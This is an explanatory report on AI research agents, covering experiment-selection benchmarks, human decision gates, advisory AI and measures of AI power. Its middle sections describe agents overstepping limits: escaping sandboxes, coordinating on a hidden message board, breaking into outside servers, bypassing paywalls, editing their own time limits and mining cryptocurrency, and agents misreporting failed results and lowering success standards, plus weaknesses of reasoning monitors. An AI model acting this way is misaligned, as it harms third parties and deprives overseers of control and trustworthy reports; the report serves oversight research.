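Once someone has chosen the problem, the best models now choose experiments at least as well as experts do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks, including selecting data to train a language model. The model under test described each experiment in words. A separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, so the model's own programming skill didn't affect the outcome. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful GPU, and last up to 120 hours in total.

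Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same limits, with the same coding agent. They had read up on the field beforehand and could not use AI to design experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best expert attempt at each task as the baseline and compared the computing time that expert and model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours

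If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, which means matching an expert's 40 hours in about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

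All the tasks gave the models a quick and reliable score to improve, which many scientists don't have. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts in the baseline could see their scores. Still, the drop suggests that part of the models' skill lies in responding to clear feedback.

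Most people and most of the stronger models won by combining known methods well, which is also how a lot of ordinary research makes progress. Among 540 of the models' final submissions, none contained a component that was new to the research literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either.

### Judging the result

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. Training the same network twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores. If those scores normally vary by two points, a one-point improvement may be luck. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and ignored any single improvement that was smaller. Fable 5.1, one of the best models in the test, rarely repeated an experiment from a new starting point.

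Agon's agents made more basic mistakes. Sun and colleagues list 22 kinds of failure, including 10 that, by their account, no agent in the system could notice. In one robotics project, the robot never touched its target in 1,280 trials, but the system reported that each trial had completed normally. An agent examined videos of the grippers closing on empty air and still accepted the results as valid.

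In another project, the program that searched for good moves had its reward reversed, so it kept exploring the worst option. When asked about the poor performance, the agent gave a plausible explanation unrelated to the bug. Agents also lowered the standard for success when a method kept failing, for example by accepting a tracking error of five meters.

Sun and colleagues don't report how often each failure happened or how often human researchers make the same mistakes, so we can't conclude from their list that people judge results better overall. The list does show that adding more AI reviewers won't necessarily catch an error, since they may all miss it.

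Some of these errors can be fixed without a person at every step. The PI agent in Tokyo avoided lowering its standards by following criteria it had set before the measurement. A laboratory could also require its AI to repeat any promising experiment and compare the gain with the normal variation. A person would then mainly need to look for problems that nobody had written a rule for, such as a robot that never touches anything.

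### Stopping and publishing

An AI that can't judge results well may also stop work on a project at the wrong time. Agon's agents sometimes dropped an idea after one negative result, though a first experiment often fails because of a bug. At other times they declared a project ready to write up before finishing its main experiments.

Agents can also be too quick to stop and ask for help. In one case, Agon wasted a night of computing time waiting for a human decision it didn't need. More human control would not have helped there.

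Persistence seems to be improving. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, 21% of attempts by GPT-5, a model from 2025, found an improvement after 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. A fixed rule can replace the AI's judgment about when to stop. Chen and colleagues ended each search after 48 hours, or earlier if the results stopped improving.

A rule like this works for ending a search, but publishing is different because other people may rely on the paper. AI reviewers are unreliable here too. Reviewers built on several companies' models gave one Agon draft high scores, although human readers found its abstract absurd. The abstract opened with "In eight of the nine experiments that we conducted", before saying what the research was about.

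### Testing human decision gates

A human decision gate makes an AI wait for a person at one of these points. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested gates in a later version of the economics system. They compared two versions of it on four datasets, with 25 runs for each combination, or 200 runs. A follow-up of 80 runs brought the total to 280.

Both versions used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave the same instructions to the agents they had in common. In the unconstrained version, the model wrote its own code to prepare the data and do the statistics, and each stage led automatically to the next. The other version made three changes:

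- It restricted the language model to reasoning, such as proposing questions and interpreting results.
- It prepared the data and did the statistics with fixed code.
- It stopped at three gates, where a person chose the question, reviewed the plan for showing cause and effect, and decided whether to publish.

The person approved the plan before seeing the final results, so they couldn't choose a method for its exciting answer. Three experts then checked whether each study was feasible, whether its causal claims were credible, and whether its text matched its results.

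| Dataset | Critical failures, unconstrained | Critical failures, with all three changes |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, a large collection of health data | 64% | 12% |
| A Chinese survey of health and nutrition | 72% | 16% |
| A Chinese survey of people aged 45 and over | 64% | 20% |
| Population registers from Qing-dynasty China | 88% | 16% |
| All four | 72% | 16% |

The unconstrained version produced more studies whose main fault was invented references or evidence (21 versus 3) and more whose text misinterpreted the results (18 versus 3).

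Zhu and colleagues had predicted that the changes would help most with data the model knew little about. The largest improvement was on the Qing-dynasty registers, for which a search of PubMed, a database of medical literature, returned only two results. But the other three datasets don't fit the pattern, because the survey of older people had fewer search results than the other two but improved the least.

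The fall from 72% to 16% doesn't measure the gates' effect, because the fixed code changed at the same time. The 80-run follow-up on the Chinese surveys, with 20 runs in each group, separated the effects of the two changes.

| Critical failures | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

The gates lowered the failure rate with either kind of code, and the fixed code lowered it more. Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs with gates failed, compared with 21 of 40 without them. With samples this small, that difference could be due to chance. All three gates were also on or off together, so nobody can tell whether choosing the question helped or only the final check did.

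It is also unclear how the fixed code helped. The experts named data-processing errors as the main fault in only one failed study from each version, including the version in which the model wrote the code. They recorded just one main fault per study, so such errors may have contributed to other failures.

The definition of failure also favors the gates. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if a person at the publication gate refused to approve a flawed study, since that kept a bad paper from going out. The unconstrained version had no gate and couldn't succeed that way. On credibility alone, 35 of the 100 studies with all three changes fell short, more than twice the 16 that counted as failures. So at most 65 were sound on all three measures, compared with 28 in the unconstrained version. That is still a large improvement, but part of the headline result comes from people blocking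 flawed papers.

A refusal can still be valuable. In one run, the AI studied whether a health insurance program in rural China had affected inflammation. It compared rural people with urban people, which works only if the two groups had similar trends before the program began. A statistical check showed that they didn't, but the AI played this down in its early drafts. Later AI reviews gave the problem more weight, and the person at the publication gate then refused to approve the study.

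### How much attention a gate needs

Gates use up human attention, and Zhu and colleagues offer a simple model of when they are worth it. A researcher divides their attention between a gate at one stage of the work and general oversight of the project. The best share for the gate is

*λ* = ln(*χna* / *b*) / *a*.

Here *n* is the number of candidate outputs the AI produces at that stage, while *a* and *b* measure how much attention helps at the gate and in general oversight, respectively. *χ* is higher when the candidates are closer in quality, which makes them harder to manage under the model's assumptions. With *χ* = 2 and *a* = *b* = 4, the gate should get 58% of the researcher's attention if the AI produces 5 candidates, and 92% if it produces 20. If *χna* is no larger than *b*, the best share is zero and the stage should have no gate. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how people spent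 their attention, so their experiment doesn't test this formula.

People can easily run short of attention. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026), twelve Microsoft researchers working in three teams had 100 minutes to produce a paper with AI tools. All three teams reported that the AI produced material faster than they could evaluate it. Observers logged 33 exchanges with the AI and recorded no decision about the output in 27 of them, though they may have missed some decisions. One team stopped using AI to design its experiment. The short deadline probably made the shortage of attention worse, and the study had no comparison group without AI.

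The developers of Atria Dawn had more time, but each of their decisions came to cover more work. Among 22 people, the median number of agent actions per human instruction rose from 11 to 28.5 in four weeks. Many researchers also turned off the agents' permission requests so long runs wouldn't stall. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that convenience, not a deliberate decision about authority, determined what the agents could do without asking.

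### Setting destinations or choosing questions

Le Cong, the Stanford researcher who co-founded LabOS, wants people to keep deciding the direction of research. In an interview with GEN, a biotechnology magazine, he called the self-driving laboratory a bad idea and said research should instead work like a self-driving car, in which people set the destination but don't have to drive. Scientists would set the objectives and constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, while AI carried out the experiments. He would also instruct the AI to get human approval for any action not in the protocol.

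The evidence on judging results supports leaving many of these planning decisions to people. If an AI can overlook a robot that never touches its target, somebody who understands the experiment should check the results before others rely on them. People also have to live with the consequences of a research program, so they have a claim to choose its goals even if an AI could choose well.

The comparison with a car is less convincing for research questions. A passenger knows the destination before the trip, but research often reveals that the original question was the wrong one. The AI running the experiments may see signs of this before people do, and work on the wrong question could continue until a person has time to read its report.

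People who build more autonomous laboratories would let agents choose questions too, as the Tokyo group did. The best argument for this is that an AI can consider far more questions than a person can and drop the bad ones quickly. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting with an experienced researcher's idea. Human judgment may also lose any advantage it still has. Sun and colleagues call their list of failures a snapshot, and Guo and colleagues don't expect people to always be better at predicting which directions will succeed.

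Both sides could be right about different kinds of research. The agents did well at choosing directions where a trial took half an hour and produced a clear score. Nobody has shown the same for questions that take months and have no agreed measure of success. Researchers could test this directly by giving several laboratories the same goal, letting an AI choose the questions in half of them and people choose in the rest, and having outside experts judge the findings a year later without knowing who chose.

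Until someone does this, a PI could let the AI pursue any question within the approved goal that costs less than, for example, $500 to test, and still require approval for questions that need months of staff time. The PI would then have few enough proposals to read each one carefully.

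## When research agents took access or computing they were not given

A rule that an AI must ask before spending more than $500 on a question works only if the AI follows it. Agents doing research and other technical work have sometimes exceeded their limits. In the most serious known case, OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised some of the computers its researchers use.

### OpenAI's agents and the tasks they couldn't solve

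The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved.

In earlier training runs, agents had found that they could use a shared service for installing software to leave notes for one another and reach the internet. During the test, agents that got stuck set up a message board on that service. They exchanged discoveries and pooled the computing power of runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

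Some agents then looked for answers on other companies' computers. One took over a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, to search for a solution that an earlier test might have left there. The customer had set it up so that anyone on the internet could run code in it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By July 19, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

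The extra access and computing did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the hidden code by cheating. They kept working for days because they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the code. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

According to OpenAI, the agents also had no safe way out of an impossible task. The company now trains its models to ask for clarification or stop in that situation. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's servers because its task didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead, though neither agent had the authority to allow it. Some of the agents that found the message board refused to take part. Because an agent may accept permission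 from any other agent, a laboratory where agents take instructions from a PI agent should use software to verify who gave the permission.

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using the message board and the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant that activity was. The investigation that uncovered the break-ins began on July 19, when a security alert flagged unusual use of login credentials. OpenAI had monitors that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

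### Restrictions that Claude worked around

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports four kinds of milder cases in work that looks more like ordinary research. Claude used a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

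The tasks included scientific analysis and data collection, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. In most cases, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of this behavior. But people often give agents unclear tasks, so a laboratory can't rely on its instructions always being clear.

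The paid data example shows how a real need can lead to a wrong action. Suppose the AI that directs the yeast laboratory needs a dataset that costs $30. It could ask for the money, look for a free substitute or report that it can't finish the analysis. If it bypasses the payment page instead, the analysis may be good, but the AI has overruled both the seller and whoever set its budget.

Claude models did more harm in Anthropic's own hacking tests. Anthropic found four incidents in which they broke into real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it to them. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to get an email account, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. In another, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its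 task. A third model stopped its attack when it identified the systems as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record.

Nobody at Anthropic noticed these incidents as they happened. The company found three by searching about 141,000 records of past tests, but missed the fourth, which happened in January, until August. A later search of 481 million records, including many from ordinary training and evaluation, found nothing else as serious. Such behavior was common in one test, though. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking challenge that the UK AI Security Institute gave it with internet access deliberately switched on.

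### Earlier cases at Sakana and Alibaba

Agents exceeded resource limits before they could hack well. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, a system that wrote machine learning papers by itself. When some of its experiments ran past the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept launching new copies of itself until a person stepped in. It also once saved nearly a terabyte of copies of a network during training.

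The AI Scientist may have needed more time for some experiments, and its design gave it no way to ask a person. The runaway copies and the terabyte of files look more like bad programming than an attempt to gain resources. But a laboratory pays for the computing either way, and a limit that the agent can't edit prevents both accidental and deliberate overuse.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers, reports that an agent called ROME used some of the GPUs available to it during training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to, and the mining took computing away from the training. The company's cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an outside intruder, but traced the activity to the agent by matching the alert times with records of its actions.

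### Needing a resource and taking it

| Case | Did the task need the extra resource? | Could the agent ask or stop? | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana | Possibly more time, though faster code might have been enough | It couldn't ask for more time | The researchers |
| Alibaba | No | Unclear, but it had no reason to mine | A firewall, then the researchers |
| OpenAI | No, since most agents already had the code | It had no safe way out | A team in May, a security alert in July |
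| Anthropic, hacking tests | Unclear | One model was unable to abort | Anthropic, in later searches |
| Anthropic, other tasks | Sometimes, as with paid data | It could have stopped | Anthropic |

These cases are poor evidence that AIs that do research need more computing or wider access. An agent that takes a resource may have misunderstood the task, as OpenAI's agents did, or may be doing something unrelated. A PI who finds that an AI has exceeded its limit by 50 GPU-hours should therefore ask what the extra hours produced before raising the limit.

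Several of the cases involve tasks that the agent couldn't finish. In a simulated hacking test with no permitted solution, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable before giving it to a model.

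A research laboratory can't do that, because nobody knows in advance whether a question has an answer. The AI in the yeast laboratory might spend a month looking for a gene that protects against acid when no such gene exists. It needs to be able to report failure without penalty, and it needs somewhere to request more resources, like the Toronto chemistry agent's chat room.

Training also affects whether an agent uses that option. OpenAI found that a training run that led to the model behind most of the July break-ins had rewarded agents for probing their computer systems, and that they did so more and more often during the run. Anthropic tested the same idea by training a model on 80 flawed exercises that an AI could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. The same model behaved much better in those simulations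 before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. All of them faced the same obstacles, so the difference came from what the models had learned.

Monitoring will still be necessary even if training improves, but monitors that read an AI's reasoning have weaknesses. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable as models gain control over what they write (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Records of resource use don't depend on the AI's explanation. The alerts at Alibaba and OpenAI came from network traffic and login activity, and a laboratory could similarly compare its instrument log with the runs it approved.

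### Taking access away

OpenAI first tried to cut off its agents' access in early July, two weeks before it understood what they were doing. The agents had crashed the software service on July 4 by using it heavily. The security team removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks*, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It restarted the hacking tests, and by July 8 the agents had regained internet access and built a new message board.

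Withdrawing particular credentials failed because the agents still had the same impossible tasks and the same shared service. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the whole container service, which supplied the isolated computers that agents used in training. With no machine to run their commands, the agents couldn't look for another way in.

The shutdown came a day after the security alert but nearly eight weeks after the first signs in May. Staff cut off the agents quickly once they understood the problem, so recognizing it earlier would have helped more than a faster way to shut them down. OpenAI has since set a 30-minute deadline for the most severe alerts. If staff can't establish by then that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. The company also plans clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

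Restoring access took much longer than removing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI describes the cost as great but hasn't published a dollar figure.

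Monitoring is a permanent part of the cost. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. At that rate, a laboratory that spends $500 a month on its agents would spend about another $100 a month monitoring them.

Anthropic withdrew access similarly. After the summer's incidents, it paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, and some were still waiting for human review at the end of August. In October it switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could check its security and monitoring. The shutoff also affects harmless tests that need the web, but it means Anthropic doesn't have to predict which test will go wrong.

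### What happened to Astra's GPUs

OpenAI restricted Astra in August as a precaution. The model had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI found that a 17.2% rise in the GPUs allocated to other models offset about 85% of the 59.2% fall in Astra's allocation.

Those percentages imply that the other models had about 2.9 times as many GPUs as Astra to begin with. For every 100 GPUs that Astra-class work had before the restrictions, the changes look like this:

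| | Before | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

Total use fell by only about 2%, because researchers had other experiments ready. The July shutdown was more disruptive. It affected a service that many teams shared, and the computing used for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while the teams rearranged their work.

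The GPU figures don't include what was lost by delaying Astra. The delay may have held up some safety work, since most of the computing for Astra-class experiments in the preceding weeks had gone to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. The figures also can't show whether a company could take GPUs from an AI that was trying to keep them, because people made this change and Astra wasn't resisting it.

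An AI research director that allocates computing could move the work to other agents, as OpenAI's researchers did. That may be fine with a PI who only wants to stop one unreliable agent, but to stop a line of research, the PI would have to block it for every agent or reduce the total computing.

A laboratory can make withdrawing access less disruptive by giving each agent its own account and credentials, so that it can cut off one without stopping the rest. It also needs a plan for physical work in progress. If the PI cuts off the yeast laboratory's AI at midnight, a technician must know which cultures to freeze, or the laboratory could lose a week's growth.

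## Whether the AI needs authority or only influence

The AI could study the results and recommend what to do next, while people kept control of the money, the logins and the instruments. The PI would then have no access to withdraw. If an AI that only advises can direct research as well as one with its own budget, then ambitious research doesn't require the AI to gain power, and limits on its power would do little harm to science.

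### An AI that only gives advice

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an adviser of this kind, called "Scientist AI". It would have no goals in the world, so it should have no reason to seek power. It would explain data and estimate probabilities, and people would decide what to do with its answers.

An AI without authority could still choose experiments. It would keep several theories that fit the data, each with a probability, and look for the experiment most likely to reduce its uncertainty about which is right. Suppose either gene A or gene B protects yeast from acid, and the two theories are equally likely. Deleting gene A and growing the yeast in acid would settle the question and provide one bit of information (the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds). Growing unmodified yeast in acid would provide no information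 about which theory is right, because both predict the same result. People would run the first experiment, add the result to the data and ask the AI for another. The AI would also estimate each experiment's risk of harm, so that nobody ran a dangerous one.

The idea of an AI that only advises is older than this plan. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared a "tool AI" to Google Maps, which ranks routes and leaves the choice to the driver. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about "oracles", AIs that only answer questions.

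Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that advice can change the world too. If an adviser predicts that a project will fail, the PI may cut its funding and make the prediction come true. They propose asking the AI how likely the project would be to succeed if nobody read its forecast. The AI would also start fresh with each question, so that it couldn't pursue a hidden plan from one answer to the next. But they warn that some risks of goal-seeking AI could return if people ask it for plans of action. A PI who wanted help directing research would ask for such plans all the time.

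### What an adviser loses

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AIs that only advise people will lose out to AIs that act for themselves, partly because waiting for a person slows decisions down. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, improving the program can at most double the speed.

How much this matters in a laboratory depends on how long the experiments take. The table assumes a PI who takes four hours to answer each recommendation.

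| Experiment | Time to run | Time including the PI's answer | Speedup from removing the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast culture | 20 hours | 24 hours | 1.2 times |
| Short training run | 30 minutes | 4.5 hours | 9 times |
| One injection into a mass spectrometer | 15 minutes | 4.25 hours | 17 times |

An AI that only advises is therefore nearly as fast as an independent one in slow biology experiments, but much slower in quick computing experiments. Approving work in batches removes most of the difference. With one approval for 20 injections, the AI waits four hours for approval, and the measurements take five hours. But the AI then chooses each injection itself, so it is no longer only an adviser.

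Branwen's other main argument is that an AI that chooses its own data can learn much faster than one that has to work with whatever people collected. For example, an AI might want to find the lowest of 1,000 acid levels that kills a yeast strain. It needs about 10 tests if it always tests the middle of the remaining range, but typically several hundred if somebody else picks the levels at random. In a well-known case, the Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning from human games, but became better than any human only after it played against itself.

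This is a good argument against an AI that can only answer questions about a fixed set of data, but it is much weaker against an adviser whose proposed experiments people run. GPT-5 learned from the mixtures it chose at Ginkgo, although it couldn't operate the machines. Bengio and colleagues also want people to run the experiments their AI proposes. Such an adviser loses feedback only when people turn down its proposals or take too long over them.

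Branwen adds that an AI with the power to act can always choose just to advise, so it should never do worse than an adviser. This is true only if the AI has learned when not to act, and the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' servers had not learned this.

People may also become a hindrance. In chess played by teams of people and programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes were increasingly causing these teams to lose. But the result of a chess game is known within hours, which is rarely the case in research.

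An AI adviser might also recommend that it be given more power. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, points out that the AI is one of its user's most useful resources, so the best plan it can find may be one that uses the AI. For example, the fastest way to develop acid-tolerant yeast may be to let the AI run the robots all night. A PI who gets this advice could ask for a second plan that leaves the AI's access unchanged, and see how much slower it would be.

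### When the manager can't check the advice

A person who keeps the right to decide may still have little control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Their model describes human managers and subordinates, but it also fits a principal investigator with an AI adviser.

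In the model, a manager chooses among several projects that look alike until somebody studies them. Some would turn out very badly, so nobody wants to pick one blindly. The manager learns every project's value with probability *E*, and the adviser does so with probability *e*. The manager picks her own favorite if she knows the values, and otherwise accepts the adviser's recommendation if there is one. If neither of them knows, no project is chosen.

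The adviser's choice therefore prevails when the manager is uninformed and the adviser is informed. The probability of this is (1 − *E*)*e*. With *E* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.8, it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The second column of figures shows what would happen if the manager gave the adviser the right to decide.

| Outcome | Manager has the right to decide | Adviser has the right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser's favorite | 72% | 80% |
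| The manager's favorite | 10% | 2% |
| No project | 18% | 18% |

Transferring formal authority from the PI to the AI changes the outcome only when both are informed, which happens 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8). An AI in this position already directs most of the research. Formal authority would add little to its influence, so it can't be essential to the AI's usefulness. For the same reason, a PI who keeps formal authority but rarely understands the proposals isn't much of a safeguard.

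The manager has good reason to accept the advice. Suppose her own favorite is worth 100 to her and the adviser's favorite is worth 90 on average. If she accepts the advice whenever she is uninformed, she gets 75 on average, compared with 10 if she acted only on what she knew. Even if the adviser's favorite were worth only 50 to her, she would get 46.

These results depend on several assumptions. In the model, people learn either everything about the projects or nothing, but a PI usually understands part of a proposal. The model also treats the two probabilities as independent, although a problem that baffles the PI may well baffle the AI.

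The most important assumption is that following the adviser is better on average than doing nothing. This is reasonable when the adviser is an employee who wants an easier project than the boss does. It may be false when the adviser is an AI with a badly mistaken goal, since the project that best serves that goal could be harmful.

An uninformed manager can still use her authority in that case. Aghion and Tirole give an example in which one tempting project would harm the manager. She can refuse to approve anything until the adviser gives her evidence she can check that its proposal isn't the harmful one. Similarly, a PI who can't tell whether an experiment is brilliant can insist on proof that it uses no hazardous material and costs less than $500. Checking that proof takes much less expertise than judging the science.

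In the model, an adviser doesn't always want the manager to be well informed, because an informed manager may overrule it. The adviser gains from informing her only if her favorite project would give it more than a fraction *e* of the benefit it would get from its own favorite. If *e* is 0.8, their interests have to be quite close. An AI whose goals differ from the PI's could therefore benefit from leaving a drawback out of its summary, so the PI needs some information from other sources.

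One reason for managers to give up formal authority is that employees work harder on a proposal when nobody can overrule them, so delegating can produce better proposals. This reason may not apply to an AI, which may work just as hard if its instructions tell it to.

### More results than people can read

The more proposals a PI receives, the less likely the PI is to understand each one. Suppose a PI has time to study 10 proposals a week properly, and 80% of the AI's recommendations are good.

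| Proposals per week | Share the PI understands | AI's choice prevails | Increase if the AI had the right to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 80 percentage points |
| 20 | 50% | 40% | 40 points |
| 100 | 10% | 72% | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 1% | 79% | 1 point |

The PI has the same formal authority in every row. The AI gains control just by producing more proposals, even without any bad intention.

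Some systems already produce more than a person can read. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes FARS, an automated system that began writing research papers on February 12, 2026. FARS wrote over 166 papers in more than 417 hours, about one every two and a half hours. If a careful review took four hours, one person would need nearly 17 working weeks to review what FARS wrote in about two and a half weeks.

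Pal and Mueller built software to help people decide which papers to read. It maps the papers by topic, tracks recurring weaknesses and plots each paper's novelty against its review score. Papers that rate highly on both top the reading list. The novelty measure is crude because it only reflects how rare a paper's keywords are among the other papers. The review scores come from another AI, and about three-quarters of the 103 papers analyzed scored between 5 and 6, so small scoring errors could change the order a lot. Pal and Mueller warn that mistakes in the papers and in the AI reviews may compound, and experts have not yet evaluated the software.

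Software that ranks papers can help a PI use limited time well, but it also gains real authority over what the PI reads. A PI who reads only the top ten will never find out what the ranking missed. Reading a few papers at random would help. If a tenth of the papers have a serious flaw, a random sample of ten will include at least one flawed paper about 65% of the time.

A laboratory has to measure more than the AI's permissions to find out how much control people still have. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for AI companies. One is a list of the actions an AI may take with and without human approval, which is close to a record of its formal authority. Another is a survey about major decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing compute among teams. The survey comes closer to measuring real authority because it asks, among other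 things, whether people adopted an AI's recommendation without significant changes.

A high adoption rate is hard to interpret. If a PI accepts 95% of an AI's recommendations, the AI may be excellent or the PI may have stopped reading them. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers also have a reason to understate how much they relied on AI, and therefore suggest recording how long people spend on review and how many defects are later found in work that received different levels of review. If reviewed work has as many defects as similar work that nobody reviewed, the review is achieving little.

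Human review can be worth the time when the volume is manageable, as in Zhu and colleagues' economics experiment, where a person could refuse to publish a flawed study. At 166 papers in under three weeks, the same person would have to skip or skim most of them.

### Empowerment: counting what an AI could do

AI researchers have also tried to define power mathematically, so that software could measure it or limit it. One such measure is empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the most information an agent's actions could carry about what its sensors later detect:

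Emp(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*).

Here *s* is the current situation, *A* is the action and *S*′ is the later sensor reading. *I* is the number of bits that the action reveals about the reading. The formula uses the way of choosing actions, *p*(*a*), that makes this number largest. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) emphasizes that the formula measures what the agent could do, whether or not the agent does it.

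If each of *N* possible actions reliably leads to a different result, empowerment is log₂ *N* bits. It is zero if every action leads to the same result, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains.

The Toronto task, in which an AI chose which of 28 wells to measure, shows how empowerment differs from a count of resources. Suppose the AI must choose exactly 8 wells, every request works, and all that matters is which wells have data at the end. There are 3,108,105 possible sets of 8, so the AI has log₂ 3,108,105 ≈ 21.6 bits of empowerment. If the researcher instead tells it to measure all 28, the AI gets more measurements but has zero bits of empowerment, because only one set is possible.

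| Wells the AI must measure | Instrument time at 15 minutes each | Possible sets | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 28 | 4.8 bits |
| 8 | 2 hours | 3,108,105 | 21.6 bits |
| 14 | 3.5 hours | 40,116,600 | 25.3 bits |
| 20 | 5 hours | 3,108,105 | 21.6 bits |
| 28 | 7 hours | 1 | 0 bits |

Going from 8 wells to 28 uses five more hours of instrument time and removes the AI's choice of wells. So heavy use of a resource is a poor sign of how much an AI can decide.

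This happens because the researcher ordered the AI to use the extra time. An optional higher limit works differently. An AI that may measure up to 8 wells has 22.2 bits, and one that may measure up to 28 has 28 bits, one for each well it can include or leave out. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines a version of empowerment that counts only the action sequences an agent's starting budget allows, so a bigger budget can add options but never remove them.

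The numbers also depend on what counts as a different result. If the order of the measurements matters, choosing 8 wells gives 36.9 bits and measuring all 28 gives 97.9, so the comparison reverses. Order can matter because a lucky early measurement may let the researcher stop sooner. Anyone who used empowerment to limit an AI would first have to decide which differences between results matter.

Empowerment also does not measure how much is at stake. Choosing 8 wells of dye chemistry counts as 21.6 bits, while choosing whether to release a pathogen counts as at most one bit. A 10-bit cap would therefore prohibit the harmless dye choice but still let the AI decide whether to release the pathogen.

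### Attainable utility preservation: penalizing a change in power

Attainable utility preservation discourages an AI from changing what it can do. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed it for AIs whose designers may have specified the wrong goal. They rejected empowerment partly because it depends too much on the description of the AI's possible actions.

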